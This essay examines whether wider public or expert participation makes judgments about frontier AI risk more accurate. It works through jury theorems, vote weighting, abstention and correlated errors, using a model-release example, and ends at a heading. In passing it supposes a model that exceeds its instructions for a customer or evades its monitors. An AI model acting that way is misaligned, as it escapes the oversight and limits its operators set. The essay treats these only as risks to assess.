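# Epistemic arguments that wider participation improves judgments about AI risk

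## What the argument claims, and what a better judgment about AI risk would be

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and those companies and a few governments judge how dangerous they are. Some political theorists argue that these judgments would be more accurate if more people and countries took part. This argument for participation is epistemic because it appeals to accuracy, while other arguments appeal to fairness.

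Companies currently make most of the decisive judgments about AI risk themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

Governments moved closer to such decisions during 2026. In June OpenAI agreed to let the US government review its models before release, under an executive order that Dent describes as voluntary (*OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026). In September six companies signed a safety commitment at the White House, which Duball reported as a continuation of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The six have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The pledges remain voluntary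 and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The European Commission has firmer powers. Since August it has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena argues that its officials still work partly with the developers' own definitions of safety (*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026).

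These changes bring in auditors and officials, but Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, wants to include everyone else too. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she objected that a few companies and a couple of governments were deciding on behalf of everybody. She proposed a worldwide consultation followed by citizens' assemblies.

### Accuracy, fairness and consent

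Landemore makes an epistemic claim when she writes that a wider range of minds would catch what a narrower one misses. She also writes that we owe people a say in what others are protecting them from, which would hold even if their say improved no decision. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) separates three common justifications of democracy. The epistemic one is that democracy yields better knowledge than rule by a few. The other two are that it makes the use of power legitimate and that it distributes power among moral equals.

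Different evidence would count against the epistemic argument for wider participation than against other arguments for it. If ten specialists turned out to forecast AI accidents better than any larger body, the epistemic argument would fail for forecasting, but the claim that people exposed to a danger deserve a voice would not. Similarly, a consultation might win public consent for a policy based on a bad estimate.

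The distinction is old in environmental regulation. The US National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) adopts a division of the reasons for participation into normative (democracy requires it), instrumental (it makes decisions more legitimate) and substantive (it makes them more rational). The substantive reasons are what this report calls the epistemic argument. A later review, the National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), concluded that participation improves the quality of agencies' decisions when they do it correctly, and counted legitimacy as a further benefit. That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as doing it correctly, and the 1996 panel had admitted that there was little systematic knowledge about what works.

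Landemore cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas the model's answers were less biased than the standard version's. She takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. But the experiment measured the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the same people would have judged the model's dangers well.

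### A short history of epistemic democracy

Aristotle compared the judgment of the many to a feast to which everyone contributes, which may be better than a dinner at one person's expense. The comparison supports pooling what people know, but it leaves open how many people should take part. The members of an oligarchy pool their knowledge too, and the Athenian assemblies excluded women and slaves.

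In 1762, Rousseau described voting as a judgment about what the common good requires. On his view, a citizen in the minority learns that he was mistaken. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, a majority becomes almost sure to be right as the number of voters grows. Others later connected this result to Rousseau's idea.

John Stuart Mill valued open debate as a way of finding errors, but he wanted extra votes for the educated. He also thought an elected assembly was unfit to draft laws and should instead criticise and control the trained few who drafted them. John Dewey, writing in the 1920s, emphasised experience. He argued that the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches, even if a shoemaker has to mend it.

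The contemporary philosopher David Estlund argues that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election, because it gives every citizen's wishes equal weight. People who prefer the election must therefore expect it to decide better than chance. Estlund claims only that democratic procedure tends to do better than chance, not that every democratic decision is right, and he doubts that Condorcet's theorem explains this tendency.

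Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, warns against reading this history as a single tradition, since almost none of these writers defended the wisdom of the many without reservation. She also sets out three conditions that the philosopher Joshua Cohen laid down in 1986. There must be a standard of correctness independent of the vote's outcome, votes must express beliefs about that standard rather than personal wishes, and people must be ready to revise their beliefs in light of what others believe. Schwartzberg's main worry is that many political questions may have no right answer in Cohen's sense. Whether a question about AI risk has one depends on the question.

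### Five tasks inside one judgment

"Judging AI risk" covers at least five tasks, which are close to the commitments that developers of the most capable models make when they sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, these developers commit to identifying risks, analysing them, determining whether they are acceptable, reducing them, and reporting to the regulator.

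Hazard identification means listing the ways something could cause harm before estimating how likely each is. Whether a model can contribute to a given harm is a matter of fact, which a test or an accident may reveal. Nobody can confirm that a list is complete, but people discover that it was incomplete when a harm occurs that was not on it.

Probabilities are harder to check, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether an estimate was accurate. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 2 per cent chance, another gives it 0.1 per cent, and no disaster comes, the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.02 (0.999 divided by 0.98). Researchers therefore score forecasters over many questions that resolve within months or years. This method cannot be used for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to do the scoring. It is also unreliable for successful warnings, because precautions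 can prevent the event that would have shown the forecaster was right.

The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* (1983) places decisions about what risk is acceptable outside the scientific assessment of risk, because they necessarily involve value judgments. No experiment can show that a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is tolerable. Such decisions may still be mistaken. Ahissar's *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, distinguishes universal truths, for which the correct vote is the same for everyone (such as whether a defendant is guilty), from relative truths, for which the correct vote depends on each voter's interests, values or goals. On this view, people can misjudge which risks suit their own values, and laboratory staff can misjudge which risks other people would accept.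 One way to check is to ask those people after they have had time to learn about the matter.

Choosing safeguards involves both a factual question, what a safeguard does, and a value question, whether its benefit justifies the delay and expense. The factual question is hard to answer because nobody observes what would have happened without the safeguard.

The remaining task is checking whether those in charge did what they said they would do. Because this concerns past actions, anyone who can see the records can establish it now, though getting access to them is the usual obstacle.

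Facts and values are hard to separate, which makes it difficult to leave the facts to specialists and the values to the public. The 1983 committee's main example was cancer. Regulators had to estimate the effect of small doses on people from the effect of large doses on animals, and several mathematical curves fitted the animal data reasonably well but diverged widely at the doses people meet. The largest experiment of the time used 24,000 animals and could measure only the dose that raised the incidence of tumours by 1 per cent, while regulators often cared about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Biology ruled out some of the curves, but somebody had to choose among the rest. Martino Lena finds similar choices in AI testing, where developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions.

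### An example: whether to release a model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can work alone on a computer for days. The developer's tests show that the model can find unknown security flaws in widely used software. The developer wants to sell access to it next month. The question of whether the model is safe enough to release has the following parts.

| Task | Question about this model | When someone could check the answer |
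|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | How could release lead to serious harm? Criminals might attack hospitals with the model's help, or the model might exceed its instructions while working for an ordinary customer. | When a test or incident shows a hazard to be real; never for the list as a whole |
| Estimating probabilities | How likely is it that such an attack shuts down a hospital within a year? | After a year for the event; after many forecasts for the forecaster |
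| Deciding what risk is acceptable | Is that chance worth taking, given the flaws that defenders would find and repair? | No date settles it, but informed people can say what they would accept |
| Choosing measures | Would selling only to vetted customers at first lower the chance more than a filter on suspicious requests? | Partly before release, by trying to get round each safeguard; partly afterwards, from incidents |
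| Checking conduct | Did the developer run the tests it promised, and did it vet its customers? | At any time, given access to the records |

A developer could estimate the chance of an attack correctly and still release a model that most people would think too dangerous. It could also share everybody's values but fail to consider how an attack would affect hospitals.

### Four ways of widening participation

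"More people should take part" can mean several things:

- A mass vote or consultation reaches millions of people, each of whom gives the question a little time.
- A citizens' assembly is a body of randomly selected people who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Its advocates, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, expect it to use the public's varied knowledge without the polarisation of ordinary politics.
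- Affected groups are the people on whom the harm would fall. In the release example these include patients and the technicians who keep hospital computers running. They take part because of what their position teaches them, and they need not be typical of the public.
- A broader pool of experts adds specialists from more countries and fields, such as hospital engineers, criminologists and insurers. It may include no lay people at all.

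An argument for one kind of wider participation need not support another. Condorcet's jury theorem is about the effect of large numbers, so it supports a referendum more than an assembly of a hundred people. Dewey's point that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches is a reason to ask hospital technicians where an attack would do harm, but not to ask them how likely a model is to evade its controls. Someone persuaded that American laboratories overlook what foreign specialists know could consult those specialists without involving anyone else.

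Ahissar reaches a similar conclusion by comparing institutions. When the right answer is the same for everyone and voters are relatively incompetent, elected representatives outperform a direct vote. When the right answer depends on the voter, a direct vote tends to do better, even if voters are only slightly more reliable than chance. She also argues against a promising case for citizens' assemblies, that they identify what suits the majority's interests or values better than the alternatives do. If she is right, this argument for a referendum on acceptable risk does not also support an assembly on the same question.

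The form of participation also has to suit the task. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that assemblies set out values in advance and later review whether institutions acted on them. In the release example, an assembly would answer the questions about acceptable risk and the developer's conduct, while others would estimate the likelihood of an attack.

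### How participation might help, and the main objection

The epistemic argument relies on five mechanisms. In voting, a majority can be right more often than its members if they have enough competence, which is the probability that a person judges a yes-or-no question correctly. In averaging, overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Landemore has built much of her case on diverse problem solving, which depends on cognitive diversity. This means differences in how people represent a problem and search for answers, rather than differences of age, sex or nationality. In discussion, people pass on what they know and correct one another's reasoning. In hazard finding, people in more positions notice more ways for things to go wrong.

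The objection is that wider participation brings in people who know less about the risk. Reading the evidence about a frontier model takes specialised training, and much of it is restricted evidence, which developers or governments withhold for commercial, security or safety reasons. Insiders, such as laboratory staff and embedded evaluators, can see it, but outsiders, whether expert or lay, must judge from what is public. Because outsiders all lack the same evidence, they can all make the same mistake, however many of them take part. Giving them weight in the decision dilutes the best-informed opinion and takes time that an emergency may not allow.

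In the release example, the developer has the full test results, while the public has only the summary the developer chose to publish. This seriously limits the public's ability to estimate the chance of a hospital attack or the effect of vetting customers, but it matters much less for deciding what chance is worth taking. For judging whether the developer kept its promises, secrecy is a reason to let more people see the records, because the staff who hold them are the people being judged.

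## When more voters make a majority more accurate

Of the five mechanisms, voting has the most exact theory. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote, where one answer is correct whatever the group decides. *Jury Theorems*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry first published in 2021, sets out his two assumptions. The first is that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that it is above one half. The second is that voters are independent, so one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. If both assumptions hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

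### The formula and the numbers

Write p for each voter's competence and n for the number of voters, and let n be odd so that there are no ties. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from a group of n. The formula adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. With five experts of competence 0.8, all five are right with probability 0.3277, exactly four with probability 0.4096, and exactly three with probability 0.2048. The total is 0.942, so the majority is right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for each expert alone.

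Extra voters help because they are more likely to correct a wrong decision than to overturn a right one. If two people of the same competence join a group with an odd number of members, they can change the result only when the existing majority is a single vote. Two newcomers who are both right will correct a majority that is wrong, and two who are both wrong will overturn one that is right. Corrections are more common than new errors by a ratio of p to 1 − p, which is four to one for the experts. At a competence of 0.52 the ratio is only 1.08 to one, but each added pair still makes the majority more accurate.

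The majority's accuracy approaches certainty because of the law of large numbers. Among voters of competence 0.52, the expected share of correct votes is 52 per cent at any group size, but the actual share varies less as the group grows. Its standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,001 voters and 0.5 points with 10,001. The share is therefore much less likely to fall below 50 per cent, producing a wrong majority, in the larger group.

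| Competence of each voter | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 34% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.52 | 66% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The percentages are the chances that the majority is right. Individual competence differs by only four percentage points between the first and third rows, too little to notice in conversation. Yet a majority of 10,001 voters is almost always right with the more competent group and almost always wrong with the less competent one, because adding voters magnifies any tendency to be right or wrong. A very large vote is therefore a good way to answer a question only if there is reason to think that the voters are more likely to be right than wrong.

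The requirement is less strict when there are more than two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Robert Goodin showed that the option with the most votes in a very large group is almost sure to be correct if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. For example, if the options are to release a model, release it only to vetted customers or hold it back, it is enough for each voter to have a 36 per cent chance of choosing the correct option and a 32 per cent chance of choosing each wrong one.

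### Does lay competence on frontier AI exceed one half?

The argument for this is that an electorate needs very little knowledge for its average competence to exceed one half. Suppose 4 per cent of voters know the answer and the other 96 per cent guess at random. About half of the guessers will be right, so the average competence is 0.52. A majority of 10,001 such voters will almost never be wrong, because the guessers' votes largely cancel out and the informed voters decide the result.

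Voters can also rely on what other people know. *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Landemore 2009) draws on the political scientist Arthur Lupia's account of "big choices", which are prominent, usually offer two options, and come with simple cues that help people vote as they would if they knew more. A referendum on pausing AI development might qualify, since voters could look at which scientists and organisations backed each side. Cues are much less likely to help voters judge whether a particular safeguard will hold, because few people have heard of the safeguard and the clearest cue may be the developer's own assurance.

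The economist Bryan Caplan denies that the errors cancel. In Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), he argued that voters gravitate to the same mistakes because some false beliefs are emotionally appealing and do no harm to the individual who holds them. A small shared bias is enough to reverse the previous result. If 46 per cent of the uninformed voters choose correctly, instead of 50 per cent, competence falls from 0.52 to 0.48. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes, the philosopher Jason Brennan writes that if citizens' average competence is below one half, the theorem implies that a large electorate will almost certainly get the wrong answer.

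Caplan's evidence is mostly about economics. In one survey, 41 per cent of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest areas of the federal budget. In another, 47 per cent of non-economists thought that "too many immigrants" was a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80 per cent of economists thought it was no reason at all. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race narrowed the overall gap between the two groups only slightly. Caplan also cites research that found systematic errors in the public's beliefs about toxicology and cancer. These subjects are closer to AI risk because they involve unfamiliar technical dangers.

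The budget figure has a known correct answer, but on immigration Caplan takes the economists' view as the standard. This is reasonable where specialists largely agree, but it is harder to apply to AI risk, where they do not. Some AI specialists may also lack competence on the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 63 per cent of AI experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. Crooked Timber's *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023), a reply to Brennan and Caplan, adds that experts can be at least as eager as ordinary citizens to seize on ideologically convenient conclusions. Both points weaken the assumption that experts are highly competent, but neither shows that the public's competence exceeds one half.

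Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, discusses survey results in which 49 per cent of AI users and 52 per cent of non-users knew that AI systems "hallucinate", or confidently make things up. These figures are not competences, which also depend on how the people who didn't know would answer if asked whether a chatbot can invent facts. If they guessed at random, about three quarters of the public would answer correctly. But Mishra also describes a persistent belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database, and people who believe this would lean towards trusting the answers instead of guessing at random.

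Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, concedes that majority rule amplifies errors that citizens share. She thinks the worst case is implausible because it requires voters who both predict badly and think alike, and a liberal society encourages dissent. For technical questions, she adds the condition that citizens have time to deliberate before they vote. Frontier AI raises such questions, so her defence is much stronger for a citizens' assembly than for a referendum in which most people think about the issue for a few minutes.

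Voters can also be right about most models and still miss the rare dangerous ones. Suppose that one new model in twenty is too dangerous to release. Somebody who calls every model safe is right 95 per cent of the time but wrong about every dangerous model, and a million people who follow the same rule are wrong about the same models. The relevant test is therefore whether voters do better than chance both when a model is dangerous and when it is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this demanding kind of competence from competence averaged over all cases. The public could pass the averaged test by calling every model safe, or fail it by calling every model dangerous.

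Lay competence is therefore likely to be well above one half on some AI questions and slightly above or below it on others. Ordinary people who see the records can probably judge whether a company vetted its customers as it had promised. But nobody knows whether the public is more likely to be right or wrong about whether a model could evade its monitors. The theorem doesn't support a mass vote on questions of this second kind, because its result depends on whether competence is above or below one half.

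### When some voters know more than others

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally competent. If competence varies, adding voters who are more accurate than a coin toss can still make the majority less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unequal competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better.

If two newcomers of competence 0.6 join the five experts and everyone has one vote, the newcomers can change the result only when the experts split three to two. The experts are right by one vote with probability 0.2048 and wrong by one vote with probability 0.0512. The two newcomers are both wrong with probability 0.16 and both right with probability 0.36. They therefore overturn a correct decision about 3.3 per cent of the time and correct a mistaken one about 1.8 per cent of the time, so the group's accuracy falls from 94.2 to 92.8 per cent. Newcomers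 of competence 0.7 would raise it to 94.9 per cent. The break-even competence is two thirds, well above the one half that Condorcet's theorem seems to require.

Adding a larger crowd can lower the majority's accuracy more than adding two people, until the crowd's size starts to compensate for its members' lower competence. The following table shows the effect of adding laypeople of competence 0.52 to the five experts.

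| Laypeople added | Majority right, one vote each | Majority right, best possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 75% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With equal votes, the enlarged group does worse than the experts alone until it includes about 1,400 laypeople, far more than any citizens' assembly. An assembly of a hundred people with five experts among them as ordinary voting members would be a poor way to answer a technical question, even if every layperson were slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, calls this the flooding danger. He writes about organisations that run on blockchain software and decide by member vote, though many members have little reason to study the issue. He shows that repeatedly adding voters of low enough competence can push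 a majority's accuracy down almost to that of a coin toss, even when every voter is independent and better than chance.

Adding weaker voters to a select group lowers its average competence, but enlarging a random sample generally doesn't, because the new members come from the same population. The members of a 200-person citizens' assembly can therefore be expected to be as competent, on average, as those of a 100-person assembly. The relevant comparison is between the assembly and the experts who would otherwise decide.

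The second column of results in the table depends on giving people unequal votes. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982. If voters are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, each vote should have the weight

w = log(p/(1 − p)).

Each vote is evidence about the correct answer. If an expert of competence 0.8 votes yes, that vote is four times as likely when yes is correct as when no is, so it multiplies the odds in favour of yes by four. A yes vote from a layperson of competence 0.52 multiplies them by 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083. When votes are independent, these multipliers combine by multiplication. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote's weight is the logarithm of its multiplier, which is 1.386 for the expert and 0.080 for the layperson. The expert therefore counts for about 17 laypeople, despite being only about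 one and a half times as likely to be right as each of them.

Someone with a competence of exactly one half gets no weight, since their vote carries no information. Someone with a competence below one half gets a negative weight, since the opposite of their vote is more likely to be right. Strnad proves that when everyone has the correct weight, adding an independent voter of competence one half or more never lowers the group's accuracy. In the table, adding a hundred weighted laypeople to the five experts barely improves accuracy, but adding a thousand cuts the error rate from about 6 to 2 per cent, mainly by correcting the experts when they are closely split and the lay majority is large. Under these assumptions, it is therefore wrong to argue that laypeople know too little to contribute, although equal votes can give them too much influence.

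### Who would set the weights

Someone has to assign a number to each person's competence before the formula can be used. Educational qualifications are one possible basis. Caplan points out that Britain gave university graduates an extra vote until 1949, and suggests that educated voters hold more sensible views on economic policy. But a degree is a crude measure, since it would give a literature graduate more weight on AI than a hospital technician without a degree who knows how the network fails.

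Past accuracy, where there is a record of it, is a better guide to whose judgment to trust. But it is most informative about questions similar to those already settled, and there are few settled cases of the most serious AI dangers. Developers could assess who understands their systems, but they have an interest in the answer, and a government might too.

Giving experts extra votes can make a group less accurate than equal voting if the weights are wrong. Suppose an official believes that the five experts have a competence of 0.8 and gives each of them the weight of 17 laypeople. If their true competence on this question is 0.6, each should have the weight of about five. A group of those five experts and 1,000 laypeople of competence 0.52 would then be right about 87.5 per cent of the time with the official's weights, and 90 per cent of the time with one vote each. The best weights would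 give 91 per cent, only slightly more than equal voting, which doesn't require an official to estimate anyone's competence.

Voters could in principle set the weights themselves. Strnad describes a system in which everyone receives many votes and casts only as many as their competence warrants. If everybody had 20 votes, an expert might use 17 and a layperson one. This reproduces the best weights exactly, but only if people know their own competence and care more about making the correct decision than getting their way. Overconfident people would cast too many votes. Kling thinks the choice between the elite and the people depends on which group is more overconfident, and that it is likely the elite.

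Estlund offers a different reason for keeping votes equal. He grants that some people judge better than others, but he objects that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, and that those excluded could rightly refuse to be ruled on that basis. His objection is partly about legitimacy, but it is also epistemic, because any proxy for competence may mislead. If the person designing the group cannot tell its potential members apart, there is no reason to expect the next member to be worse than the last, and a larger group is the better choice. But this argument depends on not knowing who judges well, so it weakens as evidence about people's accuracy accumulates. On many technical questions about AI, it is not hard to find people who will do better than a random member of the public.

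### Why poorly informed voters may do better to abstain

People who know they know little can give themselves a weight of zero by abstaining. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) showed that this can be rational even when voting is free and the voter has a fairly confident opinion.

In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. The status quo is better if the alternative would be expensive, and the uninformed voters think there is a 90 per cent chance that it would be. At least one voter knows whether it would be. Everybody wants the better option given the actual cost.

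The same reasoning applies to a vote on releasing an AI model. Suppose the uninformed voters think the model is 90 per cent likely to be safe and all vote for release, while at least one other voter knows whether it is safe. An uninformed person's vote can change the result only if someone votes against release, and the informed voters do that only when they know the model is dangerous. So an uninformed vote for release can change the result only in the 10 per cent of cases where the model is dangerous, and in those cases it helps to release the model.

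If all the uninformed voters voted against release, they would block safe models. If they abstain instead, the informed voters decide. The problem is called the swing voter's curse because a swing voter, whose vote decides the result, can overrule somebody who knows better. In the model, when voters reason in this way, a large electorate almost always chooses the option that a fully informed one would have chosen, even though many voters may abstain. The model thus supports letting everybody vote, provided that people are free to abstain.

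Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested the model in an experiment, reported in *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*. They varied the share of partisans, who favour one option whatever the facts, and voters' prior beliefs about which option was better. Their subjects behaved largely as the theory predicts, and did not simply vote for whichever option looked better on their own information. This is evidence that ordinary people can grasp when to defer. But participants in an experiment can learn from the rules that someone else is better informed, whereas people who are wrong about AI often have no sign that others know more.

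Abstaining also hands the decision to whoever still votes. Strnad treats it as delegation, equivalent to dividing one's vote among the remaining voters in proportion to the votes they cast. This is harmless in the pure example, because the informed voter wants what the abstainers want. But the people best informed about a frontier model include employees whose company would profit from its release. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's voting model also includes partisans. When one side has many of them, some uninformed people do better to vote against that side than to abstain, so that informed voters can still decide the outcome. A citizen who distrusts the developer's staff might instead delegate to an outside evaluator. This requires some knowledge of who is trustworthy, but much less than judging the AI model would.

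### The case for an electorate of experts

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, briefly raise an objection that would hold even if laypeople were more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who wants experts to decide can use Condorcet's theorem too, by letting only experts vote. The paper discusses which values AI systems should follow, so its experts are specialists in ethics and other norms. But the objection also applies to estimates of risk, and the calculations support it.

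Three experts of competence 0.8 are right about 90 per cent of the time, the same as 1,001 laypeople of competence 0.52. A panel of 37 such experts is slightly more accurate than 10,001 laypeople. There are easily enough AI specialists to form such a panel, and it would be far cheaper than a referendum. The theorem shows that more voters are better than fewer of the same kind, but it gives no reason to prefer many laypeople to a moderate number of experts. Landemore's 2009 paper is consistent with this, since she says she is defending majority rule as such, including when an oligarchy uses it.

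Adding laypeople with the correct weights would improve the expert panel further, but only slightly once it has 37 members, because the panel is already right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A defender of lay participation has a stronger argument in denying that the experts meet the conditions. Their competence on the question may be far below 0.8, or they may have read the same papers and trained in the same laboratories, so that 37 of them are worth only a few independent voters. The second possibility is the more serious problem for the experts' case, but it could also undermine the calculation for the public.

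Steingrüber and Baum also share Schwartzberg's worry that there may be no right answer. The theorem assumes there is one, but supporters of democratic alignment often start out doubting that moral questions have right answers. The worry does not apply to factual questions, such as whether a model can disable a hospital's network, but experts are most likely to have a large advantage in competence on those questions.

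The case for an expert electorate gives much less support to a company keeping the decision to itself. If three of its leaders decide by majority and each has a competence of 0.8, they are wrong about one time in ten. Adding equally competent, independent specialists from other companies, universities and countries would reduce that error quickly. Even somewhat less competent specialists would help. Adding two of them to the three leaders, with equal votes, makes the majority more accurate as long as each has a competence above two thirds. On technical questions, Condorcet's theorem supports a broader pool of experts more strongly than it supports a mass vote.

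## How shared errors limit the gain from numbers

Some judgments about AI risk are numerical, such as how many hospitals an attack would disrupt. A group can make these judgments by averaging its members' estimates instead of voting. But averaging cannot remove an error that all members make in the same direction, however large the group.

### What averaging cancels

The social scientist Scott Page expresses the gain from averaging as an identity, the diversity prediction theorem:

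squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

The theorem follows from splitting each person's error into two parts. If x is one person's estimate, m is the group's average and T is the true value, the person's error is x − T = (x − m) + (m − T). Its square is (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)². The middle term averages to zero over the group because deviations from an average add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus (m − T)², and subtracting the variance gives the theorem.

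Suppose three people estimate the number of disrupted hospitals as 5, 10 and 40, and the true number is 20. Each is off by at least 10, but their average is off by only 1.7. The table shows what happens when other people join them.

| Estimates | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 40 | 18.3 | 241.7 | 238.9 | 2.8 |
| 5, 10, 40, 60, 70 | 37 | 965 | 676 | 289 |
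| 5, 10, 40, 25 | 20 | 187.5 | 187.5 | 0 |

Adding the people who say 60 and 70 nearly triples the variance, but it quadruples the average squared error and leaves the average off by 17. Different opinions help only when their errors offset the others'. The original three estimates are too low by 5 in total, so a newcomer who overestimates by 5 makes the average exactly right. A newcomer who gave the right answer, 20, would raise the average only to 18.75.

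The theorem holds for every group, including three executives of one company, so it isn't by itself an argument for wide participation. It also doesn't help anyone choose members, because nobody knows the true value beforehand. But people's answers to past questions can show whether their errors tend to coincide. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, therefore defines the diversity that matters as weakly correlated errors rather than a wide spread of estimates.

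### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

The correlation between two people's errors, written ρ, measures how far those errors rise and fall together over many questions. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they move in step. Suppose that n people's errors average out to zero over many questions, that each person's errors have variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The error of their average then has the variance

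σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

For k independent people the variance would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

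If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1, averaging the judgments of a thousand people, or a million, is about as accurate as averaging those of ten people with independent errors. For a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent people cannot exceed 1/ρ. An assembly of a hundred would therefore have most of the accuracy that a whole nation could reach by averaging, unless people's errors were very nearly independent.

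A few outsiders whose errors differ can therefore add more than many people who think alike. If specialists' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 100 specialists are worth 3.26 independent ones, and adding another 900 raises that only to 3.33. Adding five outsiders to the original 100 instead raises it to 3.57, if the outsiders' errors are independent of the specialists' and of one another's. This holds even if the outsiders' errors have three times the variance and everyone counts equally. With the best weights, the same group is worth 4.9 independent specialists. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 review of AI forecasting systems, similarly notes that when models are combined, a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can be worth more than a stronger but redundant one.

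The calculation assumes that the outsiders' errors are independent and do not lean in either direction. If all five are too alarmed because they read the same article, their combined judgment is little better than one person's.

### Where shared errors come from

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes: people rely on the same evidence, learn the same concepts and methods, or work in the same distracting conditions. For example, if every toxicologist had learned to fit the same curve to the animal data, they would all have misjudged small doses, even without speaking to one another.

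Shared evidence limits how accurate a majority can become. Suppose the public knows a series of AI models only from their developer's summaries, and one summary in ten would lead most careful readers to the wrong conclusion. The majority of a larger group will more reliably reach the conclusion each summary supports, but even with a million readers it will be right only about 90 per cent of the time.

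People may also follow the same leader. In Boland, Proschan and Tong's 1989 model, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that the correlation between two votes is π² if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters. In that case, a correlation of 0.1 means that each voter copies the leader about 32 per cent of the time.

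When the leader is wrong, a large electorate can still be right if enough people judge for themselves. A voter of competence p who copies the leader with probability π then votes correctly with probability p(1 − π), which must exceed one half for the majority to be reliable. Voters of competence 0.8 can therefore copy the leader up to 37.5 per cent of the time, but voters of competence 0.52 only about 4 per cent. Beyond that limit, a very large electorate is only as accurate as its leader.

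People who copy a well-informed scientist can each become more accurate while their majority becomes less accurate. Suppose 10,001 people of competence 0.52 each copy a scientist of competence 0.8 30 per cent of the time. Each person's competence rises to about 0.60, but the majority's accuracy falls from over 99.9 per cent to 80 per cent, because the majority is wrong whenever the scientist is. If people instead copied two such scientists, each 15 per cent of the time, and the scientists erred independently, the majority would be right 96 per cent of the time, because the copied votes would cancel out when the scientists disagreed and the remaining votes would decide the outcome.

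Shared errors weaken the case for letting voters rely on cues in a referendum on AI, because if most of the cues come from one source, the result mainly reflects that source's opinion. Delegation carries a similar danger. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), Karge cites a proof that letting people delegate their votes to acquaintances cannot guarantee a better result than direct voting, because a few delegates may accumulate most of the influence.

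### Whether AI experts think alike

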